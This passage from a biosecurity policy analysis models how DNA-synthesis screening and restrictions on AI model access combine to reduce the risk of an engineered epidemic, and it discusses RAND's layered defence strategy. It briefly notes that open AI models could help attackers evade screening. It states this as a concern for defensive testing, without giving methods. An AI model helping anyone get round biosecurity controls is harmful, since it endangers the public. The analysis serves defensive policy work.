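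The objection that screening costs too much is weaker. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite an analysis for the UK that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect similar results in the US. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on how likely an attack is. If the analysis assumed a risk ten times too high, the benefit would be about 35p for every £1. But the costs are modest, and a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic that kills millions can justify them even on fairly low estimates of the risk.

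### How screening changes the effect of model access

Suppose that better screening stops a share s of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. With Righetti's central values, the annual probability of an epidemic becomes

(1 − s) × (0.16% + 0.98% × h),

where h is the share of AI's added risk that remains after any restrictions on models. If everyone has an equally capable open model, h is 1. In the earlier illustration of restricted access, where some attackers evaded the safeguards and others turned to weaker models, h was about 0.51. Righetti's figures already reflect the controls that existed when he wrote, so s covers only improvements on those.

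| Attempts that better screening stops | Models open to everyone | Access restricted | Reduction from restricting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14% | 0.66% | 0.48 points |
| 30% | 0.80% | 0.46% | 0.34 points |
| 60% | 0.46% | 0.26% | 0.19 points |
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.05 points |

When screening is strong, an open model adds little risk, because most of the people it helps can't get the material. Restricting access then prevents about a tenth as many epidemics as it would with no improvement in screening, but blocks just as much useful research, so the case for publishing a model's weights is stronger. If screening is patchy, prevention depends more on restricting models, and a delay of a few months before open models catch up is more valuable.

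These calculations assume that access to a model doesn't affect how well screening works, but one of RAND's three main concerns about AI is that it could help people evade biosecurity controls. Suppose that screening stops 90% of attempts when developers restrict their models, but only 70% when everyone has an open model that will help with anything. The probability with open models is then 0.34% instead of 0.11%, and restricting access prevents 0.28 points of risk instead of 0.05. Strong screening is a good argument for open release only if it still works against people who use the released model. Tests with ordinary orders don't measure this, so NIST's simulated attacks should include testers with capable AI models.

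AI could also make screening more valuable by changing who the likely attackers are. A professional biologist with a laboratory and a plausible project is harder to distinguish from legitimate customers than someone with no institution. If better screening stopped 30% of attempts by people with doctorates and 80% of attempts by everyone else, it would cut Righetti's baseline risk by 43%, from 0.16% to 0.09%. In his AI scenario, where most of the risk comes from less trained people, it would cut the risk by 69%, from 1.14% to 0.35%. The 30% and 80% are guesses, but the proportional reduction is larger in the AI scenario whenever screening works better against people without doctorates.

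Governments can also improve screening after a dangerous model is public. DNA companies can refuse orders from people who have already downloaded the model, so screening is especially useful as open models spread. It can protect people only if the system exists by then, which is a good reason to build it before anyone knows whether the more worrying forecasts about AI are right.

Even perfect screening couldn't replace every other precaution. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. If a fifth of potential attackers didn't need an order, perfect screening would stop at most 80% of attempts. Screening also wouldn't prevent accidents in laboratories that already hold dangerous pathogens, since their staff have permission to work with them.

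### RAND's layered strategy

RAND's August 2026 strategy, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, has nine layers designed to detect, disrupt or deter an attacker at different points between the first idea and an attack. It is aimed at events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. COVID-19 caused roughly seven million confirmed deaths, so by that measure the strategy is aimed at events that kill 70 million people or more. That is close to the XPT's threshold of 1% of humanity and far above the 100,000 deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's question.

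Several weak measures can together form a strong defence. If each of nine measures stopped only 20% of the attempts that reached it, about 13% would get past all of them (0.8⁹). This assumes that the measures fail independently, which is optimistic, because a skilled attacker or a capable AI model might defeat several of them. If instead one attempt in ten came from someone who could evade every measure, and the nine measures worked as before on the rest, about 22% of attempts would succeed. Almost half of those would come from the most capable tenth of attackers, whom another measure of the same kind would do little to stop.

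It is therefore better to combine measures that fail for different reasons. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends several, including removing dangerous information from AI models, filtering the output of specialised biological tools, enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, and improving disease surveillance. Monrad and colleagues are extending their work beyond DNA orders to contract research companies, automated laboratories and live pathogens. They also want better ways to pass warnings to the police, because a supplier that only refuses an order leaves the customer free to continue.

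Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would save lives in a natural pandemic as well as in an attack, no matter how the attacker obtained the pathogen, so their value depends much less on whether forecasts about AI are right.
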